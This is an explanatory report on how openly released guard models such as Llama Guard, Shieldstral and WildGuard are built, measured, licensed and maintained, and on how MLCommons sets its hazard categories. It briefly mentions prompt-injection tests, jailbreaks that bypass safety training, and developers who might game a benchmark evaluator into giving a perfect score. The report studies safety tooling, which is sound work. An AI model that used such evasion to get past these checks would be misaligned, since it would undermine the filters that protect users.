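# Governance and Maintenance of Openly Released Safety Classifiers and Guard Models

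## What guard models do and how their errors are counted

A guard model is a classifier that reads a message, an image or an AI system's reply and labels it as allowed or as violating a safety policy. Deployers, the organisations that run guard models in their own products, use the labels to block content, hold it for human review or let it pass. "Safety classifier" is a broader term that also covers small models that cannot generate text. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Alibaba and several research groups have published guard models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware under the terms of a licence. These models become outdated because slang, attack methods and ideas about harm keep changing while the models' parameters stay fixed, and often nobody has committed to updating them.

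### Where a guard model sits

In a chatbot, the guard model can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. If it flags the prompt, the product refuses and the main model never runs. The guard model can also read the finished reply together with the prompt, and the product withholds the reply if it violates the policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats the two checks as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. One model can do both with a small change to its instructions. A forum or review site may have no main model, in which case the guard model reads what users post.

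A guard model's position affects who gets refused. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight language models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from at least one model. A guard model that reads only prompts would therefore refuse many requests that the main model would have handled safely. Waiting for the whole reply avoids this but wastes computation whenever the product then discards the reply. A compromise is to check the reply while the main model is still writing it. The classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained reached about 85–95% of their full-reply score after reading 30% of the text. Prompt-injection tests (attempts to slip hidden instructions to a model) make up much of their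 collection, so the gap between the shares of malicious prompts and harmful replies may differ in ordinary traffic.

Guard models differ in their inputs and outputs. The simplest ones take a piece of text and return a number between 0 and 1. The format that Inan and colleagues introduced has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's or the AI's messages, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, and the probability it gives to that first word serves as a score. Software that wraps the model can drop this score. *Llama Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, an AI company that Mozilla founded, describes a wrapper for the third version of the model that returns the verdict and the category codes but no score. A deployer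 who relies on this wrapper therefore cannot make the check stricter or looser by changing a cut-off.

### Three designs

The oldest design is the small classifier with fixed labels. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them under a policy and train the model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier learns only from the labelled examples and is never given the policy, so changing the policy requires retraining. IBM (2024) published a typical example, which has 38 million parameters, handles only English and outputs the probability that a text is toxic. It is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. IBM warns that it may flag harmless text or miss toxic text when the input is unlike its training data.

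In the second design, developers further train a general-purpose language model on examples labelled under a hazard taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories. Later guards of this kind followed the example of Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. *Opir* (2026) describes language-model guards as dominant in the current generation and much smaller classifiers as the alternative.

Papers disagree about how firmly the taxonomy is fixed in these models. Llama Guard receives its category list as part of the input, so a deployer can substitute another. When Inan and colleagues added OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples, the model's score on an OpenAI test set rose from 0.837 to 0.872, out of a maximum of 1. But Llama Guard's list and OpenAI's both cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so the gain is weaker evidence that the model can handle a wholly new category.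 *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) states that models tuned on fixed categories need retraining or relabelling before they can handle others. In *TRACE*, a comparison of 18 guard models, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list only six as supporting user-defined categories, and no version of Llama Guard is among them.

Models of the third design, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy at run time. The deployer writes the rules in ordinary language, and the model applies them to the content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI mentions two possible uses that the usual hazard lists don't cover, finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and screening out fake reviews on a review site. This design is slower and needs more computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of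 well-labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. For some risks, OpenAI combines the designs in its own products, using small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter and a slower policy-reading model to review it.

The third design, a model that reads a written policy, shifts some upkeep from the maintainer to the deployer. When the definition of harm changes, the deployer can rewrite the policy, whereas the maintainer of a fixed-label classifier has to retrain the model. Any of the three designs may still need retraining to handle a new language or a new way of disguising a request.

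### Counting the errors

A guard model can err by missing a harmful item or by flagging a harmless one. The standard measures, which Wu and colleagues also use, are ratios based on counts of these errors.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the model flags. One minus recall is the miss rate, or false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags.
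- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

A model that returns a score also needs a threshold, the score above which the deployer treats an item as violating. IBM's *Purifying AI* gives 0.5 as an example, and IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains how deployers can change the threshold in its product. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Deployers still have to choose one. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a set of validation examples and kept it fixed. This method is common, but the threshold it produces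 depends on how many of those examples are harmful.

That dependence is easy to underestimate. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful, and runs a guard model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The model catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses 200. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 4,950. Of 5,750 flags in all, 800 are right, so precision is about 14%. Now give the same model a test set in which half the items are harmful:

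| | 1% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 40,000 |
| Missed | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmless messages | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Precision | 14% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Nothing about the model has changed between the columns. If $p$ is the harmful share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f},$$

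and when $p$ is small the harmless traffic dominates the denominator. For half the flags to be correct at 1% harmful, the false positive rate in the example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

Many test sets have a share of unsafe content close to that in the right-hand column. In Wu and colleagues' test, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, as is 48% of the data that Inan and colleagues labelled for training and testing. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses two image-safety sets that are 38.1% and 43.0% unsafe, and sensibly reweights them to 25%, 10% and 5% to check whether its findings hold. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a strong result for a small guard model that reads prompts, with recall of 90.5%, a false positive rate of 4.3% and precision of 91.8%. These figures imply that roughly 35% of the test prompts were harmful.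 If 1% were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 17.5%.

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 6,998 prompt-reply pairs, of which 3.6% were harmful. Given both prompt and reply, the model as released had a precision of 17% and a recall of 45%, which implies a false positive rate of about 8%. On an evenly split test set, the same recall and false positive rate would yield a precision of about 85%, so most of the shortfall comes from the rarity of harm. Given the prompt alone, the model had a precision of 5%. Rarity explains much less of that shortfall, because the implied false positive rate is about 49%. The rate is probably this high because the guard model flagged malicious prompts that the main models went on to refuse, while Mishra and colleagues counted a pair as harmful only when the reply complied. After they retrained the guard model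 on their own labels, its precision given both prompt and reply rose to 75% and its recall to 88%. Low precision can therefore reflect rare harm, a mismatch between two definitions of harm, or both.

Usually only the deployer can measure how rare a harm is in a given product, and the rate differs by category. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a 1% failure rate means something quite different for a rare harm than for a frequent one, and proposes weighting test results by how often each kind of harm appears in real conversations.

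F1 can also hide whether a model mostly flags harmless prompts or misses harmful ones. On Wu and colleagues' prompts, Llama Guard 2 and the larger Llama Guard 3 have similar F1 scores, 70% and 73%, but the older model errs mainly by flagging harmless prompts and the newer one by missing harmful ones. A deployer who compared only their F1 scores would not see that replacing one with the other changes the main type of error.

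Whether 14% precision is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the product refuses them automatically, 4,950 harmless messages go unanswered. The low precision is easier to tolerate if flagged messages only go to a second, slower check. That check can skip the 94% of messages that weren't flagged, and harmful messages are 14 times as common among the ones it examines as in the original traffic.

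### What an open release contains

An openly released guard model comes with at least its weights and a licence, and usually some code for running it. The developer may also release the training data, the instructions that the labellers followed, the training code and test results. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) prefer the word "open" to "open source" because many releases include only some of these components. Their paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, is the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University organised.

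Licences vary too. IBM's small classifier is released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work. OpenAI uses the same licence for gpt-oss-safeguard but attaches a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). Llama Guard 3 is released under Meta's community licence, and users must obtain access before downloading it.

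Developers withhold training data more often than any other part of a guard model. Wu and colleagues report that 13 of their 18 guard models were trained wholly or partly on in-house data. Someone who wants to repair such a model can train it further, but cannot check the original examples for errors or retrain the model from scratch without them. Without the labelling guidelines, a new maintainer would also have to guess what counted as harmful. Even with shared guidelines, two people who labelled the same 1,050 prompt-reply pairs for Mishra and colleagues differed, with one marking 161 as harmful and the other 103. Poor disclosure is common among open models generally. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence.

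A promise of upkeep is seldom part of the package. Apache 2.0 in fact supplies the work "as is", without warranty.

### The work of maintenance

Keeping a guard model useful involves retraining it as language and threats change, retesting it after each change, publishing numbered versions, fixing the software around it, extending it to new languages, and giving deployers a way to report errors. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) sorted 2.76 million recorded changes to models of all kinds on the site and classed 89.3% as improvements to existing features, 6.1% as new features or variants, and 2.46% as corrections of errors.

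Guard models need retesting when they are retrained, because training that fixes one category can make another worse, and an old test set may no longer resemble what users write. Version numbers let a deployer tell which model produced a given result and return to an earlier version if a new one does worse. But *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that for 57% of major version releases and 65% of minor ones, the owner's repositories lacked the connecting earlier or later version.

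A model can stop working even when its weights stay the same, because the software needed to run it changes. *Bolo* (2026) describes an attempt to run Hugging Face models with above-average download counts using the site's standard code. Many failed, often because a software component would not load or an input had the wrong form. Mozilla.ai's wrapper has a related compatibility problem. It supports Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, partly because the newer model needs image-processing components that the wrapper does not include.

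Supporting a new language requires new examples and tests. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard only on English examples and said they could not guarantee adequate performance in other languages; the third version covers eight languages. A deployer who sees a wrongly blocked message needs a way to report it to the maintainer, who holds the training data. Otherwise, the error goes uncorrected.

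A maintainer who does all this still cannot push the result to users. A downloaded guard model is a set of files on the deployer's hardware. It can run without contacting the publisher, so the publisher cannot patch it, switch it off or see its errors. Deleting the original page stops downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. François and colleagues count this independence as an advantage, since deployers keep full control of their safety tools and avoid unexpected model updates.

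It also means that each deployer has to notice a new version, test it, reset the threshold and make the switch. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects that use downloaded models and found changes to those models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third of the rate for ordinary software libraries. The projects tended to add models and keep the old ones. With hosted models, which run on the provider's machines, the provider can make users switch by shutting the old version down. Even then, users are slow. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that 72% of the code changes that moved open-source applications off a retired model came after the shutdown date. But requests to a retired model fail after shutdown, so somebody eventually notices, whereas an outdated guard model on a deployer's own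 server keeps returning labels as before.

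## Llama Guard and the other models that large developers release

A publisher that wants to correct an open guard model has to release a new one and hope that deployers switch. Meta has done this three times with Llama Guard. The series is one of the longest-running of its kind, and its papers and model cards (the documentation that accompanies a model) show what a large developer changes and keeps between versions.

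### From version 1 to version 3

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 under Purple Llama, a project for sharing security tests and safeguards. In *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), Meta promised permissive licences for research and commercial use. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, because others could run it cheaply. They took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published and generated replies with an internal Llama model. Meta's red team, the staff who probe its models for weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and replies, producing 13,997 pairs sorted into six harm categories and "safe".

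The categories were very uneven in size. Criminal planning had 3,915 prompts, while suicide and self-harm had 89. Inan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the data for testing, which leaves roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing. They called their category list a sample and did not claim it covered every risk.

Later versions replaced the list with the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Each version also used a newer Llama model as its base.

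| Version | Released | Base model | Parameters | Languages | Images | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | English | No | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Spring 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | English | No | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Eight | No | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Autumn 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 11 billion | Several, for text alone | One per prompt | 13 |
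| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion | Eight tested | Several per prompt | 14 |

Version 3 also came in a small size for phones. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, removed 4 of the small model's 16 layers and stored its weights as 4-bit numbers. They also cut the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) to the 20 that Llama Guard needs, which are "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 and a few marks. The compressed model takes up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the original size, and its F1 on Meta's English test is practically the same (0.904, against 0.899 before compression). The short output layer may make later changes harder. It has no token for the number 15, so a deployer who needs another category would probably have to redefine one of the existing fourteen.

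*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Llama Guard that also handles images. Its training data comprised 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 replies, some labelled by people and the rest by Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. Prompts with images were hard to judge without the reply. If a user sends a photo of several objects and asks how to buy "this", whether the prompt is harmful depends on which object the user means. On Meta's test, the model caught 92% of harmful replies but only 62% of harmful prompts.

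Meta took the category names from MLCommons but also had to decide what the privacy category would cover in images. Chi and colleagues trained the model to treat any attempt to identify a real person from a photo as a privacy violation, whether or not the identification is correct. The text-only versions had no such rule.

### How Meta built version 4

On 29 April 2025, Meta announced Llama Guard 4, a single guard for text and images, in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends Llama Guard 4 as a direct replacement for the 8B and 11B models of Llama Guard 3, and keeps the 1B model for phones and similar devices.

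The base model, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called a router sends each token to one of sixteen sub-networks, the "routed experts", while another sub-network, the "shared expert", processes every token. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces much of Meta's model card, explains that Meta made the model small enough to serve as a filter by deleting the router and all the routed experts from these layers and keeping only the shared expert. The result is a dense model, which uses all of its 12 billion parameters for every token and fits on a single GPU. Meta then began safety training without any further pretraining. Because the shared expert had been trained alongside the routed experts, the safety training presumably had to make up for their absence as well as teach the new task.

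Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on the combined data behind Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. It added examples with several images, mostly two to five, and more non-English text, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. About three quarters of the mixture is text only. Some of the English examples may be old. Fedorov and colleagues trained their version 3 model on the English data from the first Llama Guard, whose prompts Anthropic had collected by 2022. If Llama Guard 3-8B used the same data, a labelling mistake from 2023 could have carried over into version 4, and nobody outside Meta could find it.

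According to Meta's documentation, the model cannot judge an image without accompanying text, and that text should be in English. Meta also does not support using the model on AI-generated images, which a deployer who accepts uploads from the public can hardly keep out.

Meta also publishes two sets of category definitions. The model card defines "sexual content" as replies that contain erotica, and the template in Meta's documentation adds depictions of nude adults. The card's definition of "specialized advice" covers false assurances that a dangerous activity is safe, but the template's doesn't. Llama Guard reads the definitions as part of its input, so a deployer who copies the template gives the model a different policy from the one on the card. Meta's published scores don't show how much the difference affects the results.

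### Meta's figures for version 4

Meta tested version 4 on replies, using an in-house test set. The first three columns of figures below are Meta's, and the fourth is the change from version 3 in percentage points. The last two are calculated from Meta's figures.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Change in F1 | Implied precision | Implied unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +8 | 55% | 16% |
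| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | 0 | 63% | 10% |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +8 | 35% | 11% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +17 | 45% | 11% |

Meta left precision out, but anyone can recover it from F1 and recall. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and F1 score $F$, the definition of F1 rearranges to

$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F} = \frac{0.61 \times 0.69}{1.38 - 0.61} \approx 0.55.$$

So a little over half of the model's flags on the English test were correct. Precision also depends on how many test items are unsafe, which makes it possible to work out that share too. If $p$ is the unsafe share and $f$ the false positive rate, then

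$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P f}{(1-P) R} = \frac{0.55 \times 0.11}{0.45 \times 0.69} \approx 0.19,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.16$, or about one unsafe item in six. These results are approximate. Meta rounded its figures and averaged them over 13 categories (or, for the second row, over seven languages), and an average of F1 scores is not quite the F1 of the averages.

A test set with one unsafe item in six is closer to real traffic than the evenly split sets common in research, but its share of unsafe items is still far higher than many services would see. If 1% of a service's 100,000 English replies were harmful, version 4 would catch 690 of the 1,000 harmful replies and wrongly flag 10,890 harmless ones. About 94% of its flags would be mistakes. A product that withheld every flagged reply would block 11% of its harmless replies.

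In the seven other languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), the model flags only 3% of harmless replies but misses 57% of harmful ones, and its recall is two points lower than version 3's. With a single image it misses 59%. Its gain over version 3 on several images is large, partly because version 3 accepts only one image and Meta gave it just the last of each set.

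### What an in-house test set hides

Meta published scores for Llama Guard 3 in 2024. In 2025, it reported Llama Guard 4's scores and how much they had changed from version 3. Subtracting those changes from the version 4 scores gives a second set of scores for the version 3 models.

| | Meta's 2024 test | Meta's 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B, English: F1 | 94% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, English: false positive rate | 4% | 14% |
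| Llama Guard 3 Vision, replies: recall | 92% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, replies: false positive rate | 2% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, replies: F1 | 94% | 30% |

The test must have changed a great deal, most likely because Meta collected harder examples or labelled them differently. A lower share of unsafe items would reduce F1, but it cannot explain the fall in recall or the rise in false positives, because neither measure depends on that share. Meta's decision to weight every category equally in 2025 doesn't explain much either. Chi and colleagues published an F1 for each of the 13 categories, and the unweighted average of those is 88%, far above 30%.

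It's useful for maintainers to build harder tests, but comparing the 94% in the 2024 papers with version 4's 61% would suggest that the model had become much worse, even though version 4 beat version 3 on the same test. NVIDIA's page lists the test set's collection method, labelling method and properties as undisclosed, so a deployer can't judge whether either test resembles a particular product's traffic.

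Meta warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge, which a model with fixed weights lacks. Yet Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 97% on defamation and 96% on elections in the 2024 test, among its best results. Perhaps most test items were falsehoods the model could recognise from its training, or sounded defamatory whatever the facts. Such items would not test how the model handles claims about a voting rule that changed last month.

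Meta also left competing models out of its results for version 4, on the grounds that their developers had trained them on different policies. This is a reasonable objection, which Inan and colleagues had raised in 2023, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between versions of Llama Guard. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison and got results that conflict with Meta's. They measured an F1 of 66.5% for version 4 on prompts, against 73.1% for Llama Guard 3-8B, and version 4 was also three points behind on replies. Their policy differs from Meta's too, and the gap on prompts is about 40% smaller in English alone (69.1% against 73.1%), so these results don't refute Meta's figures. They do suggest that deployers should test version 4 before replacing version 3 with it.

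### Who may change the model, and who may use it

Only Meta can publish an official Llama Guard. Its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which covers Llama Guard 4, lets users who accept it modify and redistribute the model. Users own the changes they make. Anyone who distributes an altered version must include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta.

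Meta supplies the model "as is" and makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether it is suitable. The licence contains no commitment to fix errors or publish updates. It also ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama 4 infringes intellectual property. The user must then delete the model, so a deployer in such a dispute would have to find another safety filter quickly.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses including military work, the operation of critical infrastructure, and deliberately removing safety measures. Meta wrote the list mainly with text-generating models in mind, but the licence applies it to all Llama 4 materials. An electricity company, for instance, could not use the model to help run its grid.

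The policy's last clause, which matters more for guard models, withholds the licence to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta releases Llama Guard 4 under this licence and describes it as natively multimodal. Although the clause doesn't mention Llama Guard, on a plain reading a company based in Paris or Berlin has no right to run it, even to check text.

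Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* makes exceptions that let a company based outside the EU sell products containing the model to EU customers and have developers in its EU offices work on them. Such a company can therefore run Llama Guard 4 on EU users' messages, while an EU-based competitor cannot. The same restriction covers the multimodal models of Llama 3.2, and so presumably Llama Guard 3 Vision. That leaves Llama Guard 3-8B, a text-only model based on Llama 3.1, as the largest version that an EU-based company can use.

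Meta depends on deployers to tell it about errors. In the model card, it invites users to report vulnerabilities through the Purple Llama repository on GitHub and says it will look into improvements for future versions. The use policy lists a form for reporting risky output, a page for security bugs and an email address for licence breaches. None of these channels is specifically for ordinary mistakes, such as a harmless message that the model keeps flagging, though a deployer could raise one on GitHub. Meta sets no deadline for a reply or a correction.

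Meta appears to correct Llama Guard by releasing new versions, without changing the old weights. *meta-llama / Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Protect AI's listing of that model's change history, shows mostly edits to the documentation and configuration files, the latest from March 2025.

### No successor since the turn to Muse

Meta has since moved its main effort to a new family of models called Muse. In August 2026 its developer site offered Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer alongside Llama 4. The menu on Meta's page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which describes a smaller classifier for prompt attacks, still listed no version of Llama Guard later than 4. Version 4 was then sixteen months old, and it had followed version 3 by about nine months.

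There is less evidence about the repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded in March 2025 that the Purple Llama repository was open to error reports and was last updated that February. That record predates both Llama Guard 4 and the Muse models, so it doesn't show whether Meta still maintains the code.

A deployer can still use Llama Guard 4 with a Muse model, because a guard model need not share its design with the model it protects. Their licences differ, however. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter multimodal model that Meta released on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no exclusion for the EU. A European company may therefore run Glimmer but apparently not Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model for text and images.

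### What other developers release

Several other organisations publish guard models, often under simpler terms than Meta's. The table gives the release date of each version named. IBM and NVIDIA renumber their models often, so their rows will go out of date first.

| Model | Maintainer | Version and date | Licence | Training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Google | First version, July 2024; ShieldGemma 2, for images, March 2025 | Gemma terms of use | No |
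| Granite Guardian | IBM | 3.0, October 2024; 3.3, August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 8B v3, autumn 2025 | NVIDIA's open model licence and Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | First version, September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Single release, June 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 1.0, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Mistral announced only the weights |

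According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*, NVIDIA adapted Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B to its own list of 23 categories in nine languages. NVIDIA decides what counts as harmful and when to publish a new version, but Meta's licence still applies to the underlying model. The product's full name begins with "llama" because of a naming rule in that licence.

Shieldstral, the newest of these models, comes from the French company Mistral AI. It has 3 billion parameters, reads text and images, and uses the policy-reading design. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a request in three parts: instructions that set the context and strictness, one yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The model computes a score from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the deployer can set a threshold. A deployer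 who wants separate verdicts on fourteen categories would have to ask fourteen questions, which offsets some of the reduction in computation from the model's small size.

To train Shieldstral, Mistral converted public datasets with conflicting labels into this question format. It also wrote pairs of very similar policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that the text broke one policy but not the other. This was meant to teach the model to apply the exact wording of a rule instead of memorising a fixed list of harms. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size. A European company that cannot use Llama Guard 4 can use Shieldstral to check text and images under a standard licence. The version number suggests that Mistral plans successors, but Mistral doesn't promise any in its announcement.

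Meta, IBM and NVIDIA have each released new versions of their models that cover more languages, inputs or risks, and deployers can reasonably expect another version while the company still needs one for its own products. A new version can also break software built on the previous one. Meta called its second Prompt Guard a drop-in replacement for the first but removed the separate label for injected instructions, so any software that relied on that label had to change. Deployers also can't count on another version once the company loses interest, as the wait for a Llama Guard 5 illustrates.

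The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, released WildGuard as a research result, with a paper and the training data but no schedule of later versions. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 test, WildGuard still reached an F1 of 86.4% on prompts, about 20 points above Llama Guard 4, but it did much worse at judging the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

The published data also let researchers build on WildGuard. They translated its examples, added conversations in other languages and trained PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version scored highest on prompts among the 18 models that Wu and colleagues compared. Nobody outside Meta could extend Llama Guard this way, because they don't have the original examples to translate.

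## How MLCommons decides the hazard categories

Llama Guard has taken its categories from MLCommons since version 2. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that grew out of MLPerf, a project begun in 2018 to measure how fast computers run AI models. It also maintains Dynabench, a platform for collecting test examples. MLCommons wrote its hazard list for a benchmark that grades chatbots by how often they give unacceptable replies, and developers of guard models then adopted the list to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe.

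### Who joins, who pays and who votes

A volunteer group inside MLCommons, now called the AI Risk and Reliability working group, created the list of hazard categories. According to MLCommons' *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC*, the group's first participants were three academics and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. MLCommons also invited experts from civil society and the public sector to join.

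Anyone can still join the group for free, and MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* requires no previous experience or education. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and president of MLCommons, and Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology chair the group. It meets for half an hour on Monday mornings, Pacific time, which is late evening in India.

Membership of MLCommons as a whole is a separate matter. The terms below come from MLCommons' *Get Involved*.

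| Member | Yearly dues | Joining fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10–499 staff | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| University academic | None | None | Yes |
| Non-profit or government body with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10–499 staff | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Individual, or organisation with under 10 staff | None | None | No |

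A large charity therefore pays as much as a large company and gets no vote, but votes do not settle the hazard categories. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILUMINATE* that the working group, mainly researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Consensus gives a volunteer from a women's shelter the same standing as a Google engineer if the volunteer can attend week after week, which companies can pay their staff to do.

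### From thirteen categories to twelve

The group published its first list in April 2024 as part of version 0.5, a proof of concept. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that a few of them drafted it over ten weeks, with comments from the weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 civil society experts. Most of the outside organisations they thank are British, including the Antisemitism Policy Trust and the Human Trafficking Foundation.

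MLCommons required a hazard to be widely recognised around the world as illegal, or to pose a heightened risk to society or to individuals. Thirteen categories met this standard. The proof of concept had tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It deferred tests for specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

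MLCommons launched the full benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024 with twelve categories. It moved elections into specialised advice, alongside medical, legal and financial matters, which changed what counts as a violation. Vidgen and colleagues had included elections because of the danger of misinformation, but under the AILuminate rules, the people who label replies must ignore whether electoral advice is true and check only whether it carries a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to verify it. This is probably because anyone can spot a disclaimer, while checking a voting rule takes current knowledge of the place concerned. Oddly, truth still matters for defamation, where a reply violates the policy only if it is "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

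The contents of other categories also changed. Vidgen and colleagues had listed prostitution and indecent exposure under sex-related crimes, but AILuminate's examples include neither. Prostitution is legal in some countries, so it fitted poorly with a test of international illegality. The hate category became narrower. It no longer includes encouraging violence against a protected group, which AILuminate treats as a violent crime, and now covers replies that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics.

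AILuminate also groups the categories into physical, non-physical and contextual hazards. The physical and non-physical hazards are a minimum for all chatbots everywhere. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which whoever applies the standard may leave out where they aren't relevant. For instance, an adult fiction service could leave out sexual content.

MLCommons says it left bias off its list of hazard categories because detecting it takes a longer context or repeated interactions, and the benchmark judges one reply at a time. Ghosh and colleagues describe a pilot study that addresses this by sending a chatbot pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and comparing the tone of the answers. A guard model has the same limitation as the benchmark because it also reads a single exchange and can't compare the chatbot's answer with the one somebody else would have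 received.

In mid-2026 MLCommons still used the same twelve categories, including in a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. The working group had teams for AI agents, images and other media, security, and analysis, but no team named for the taxonomy.

MLCommons has in effect built its own guard model, an evaluator that combines several classifiers to grade chatbot replies. It considered Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and an NVIDIA model as candidates. It keeps the exact models and their training data secret, because a developer could otherwise use the evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe. This secrecy makes sense for a test, but it also prevents deployers from using the evaluator as a classifier for AILuminate's definitions.

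### What Meta took and what it added

Several Meta employees helped write version 0.5, and Meta adopted the list almost immediately for Llama Guard 2, which it released alongside Llama 3 in April 2024. Meta said it did so to support the emergence of industry standards. It trained the model on eleven of the thirteen categories. It left out elections and defamation because judging either requires up-to-date facts, but Llama Guard 3 covered both.

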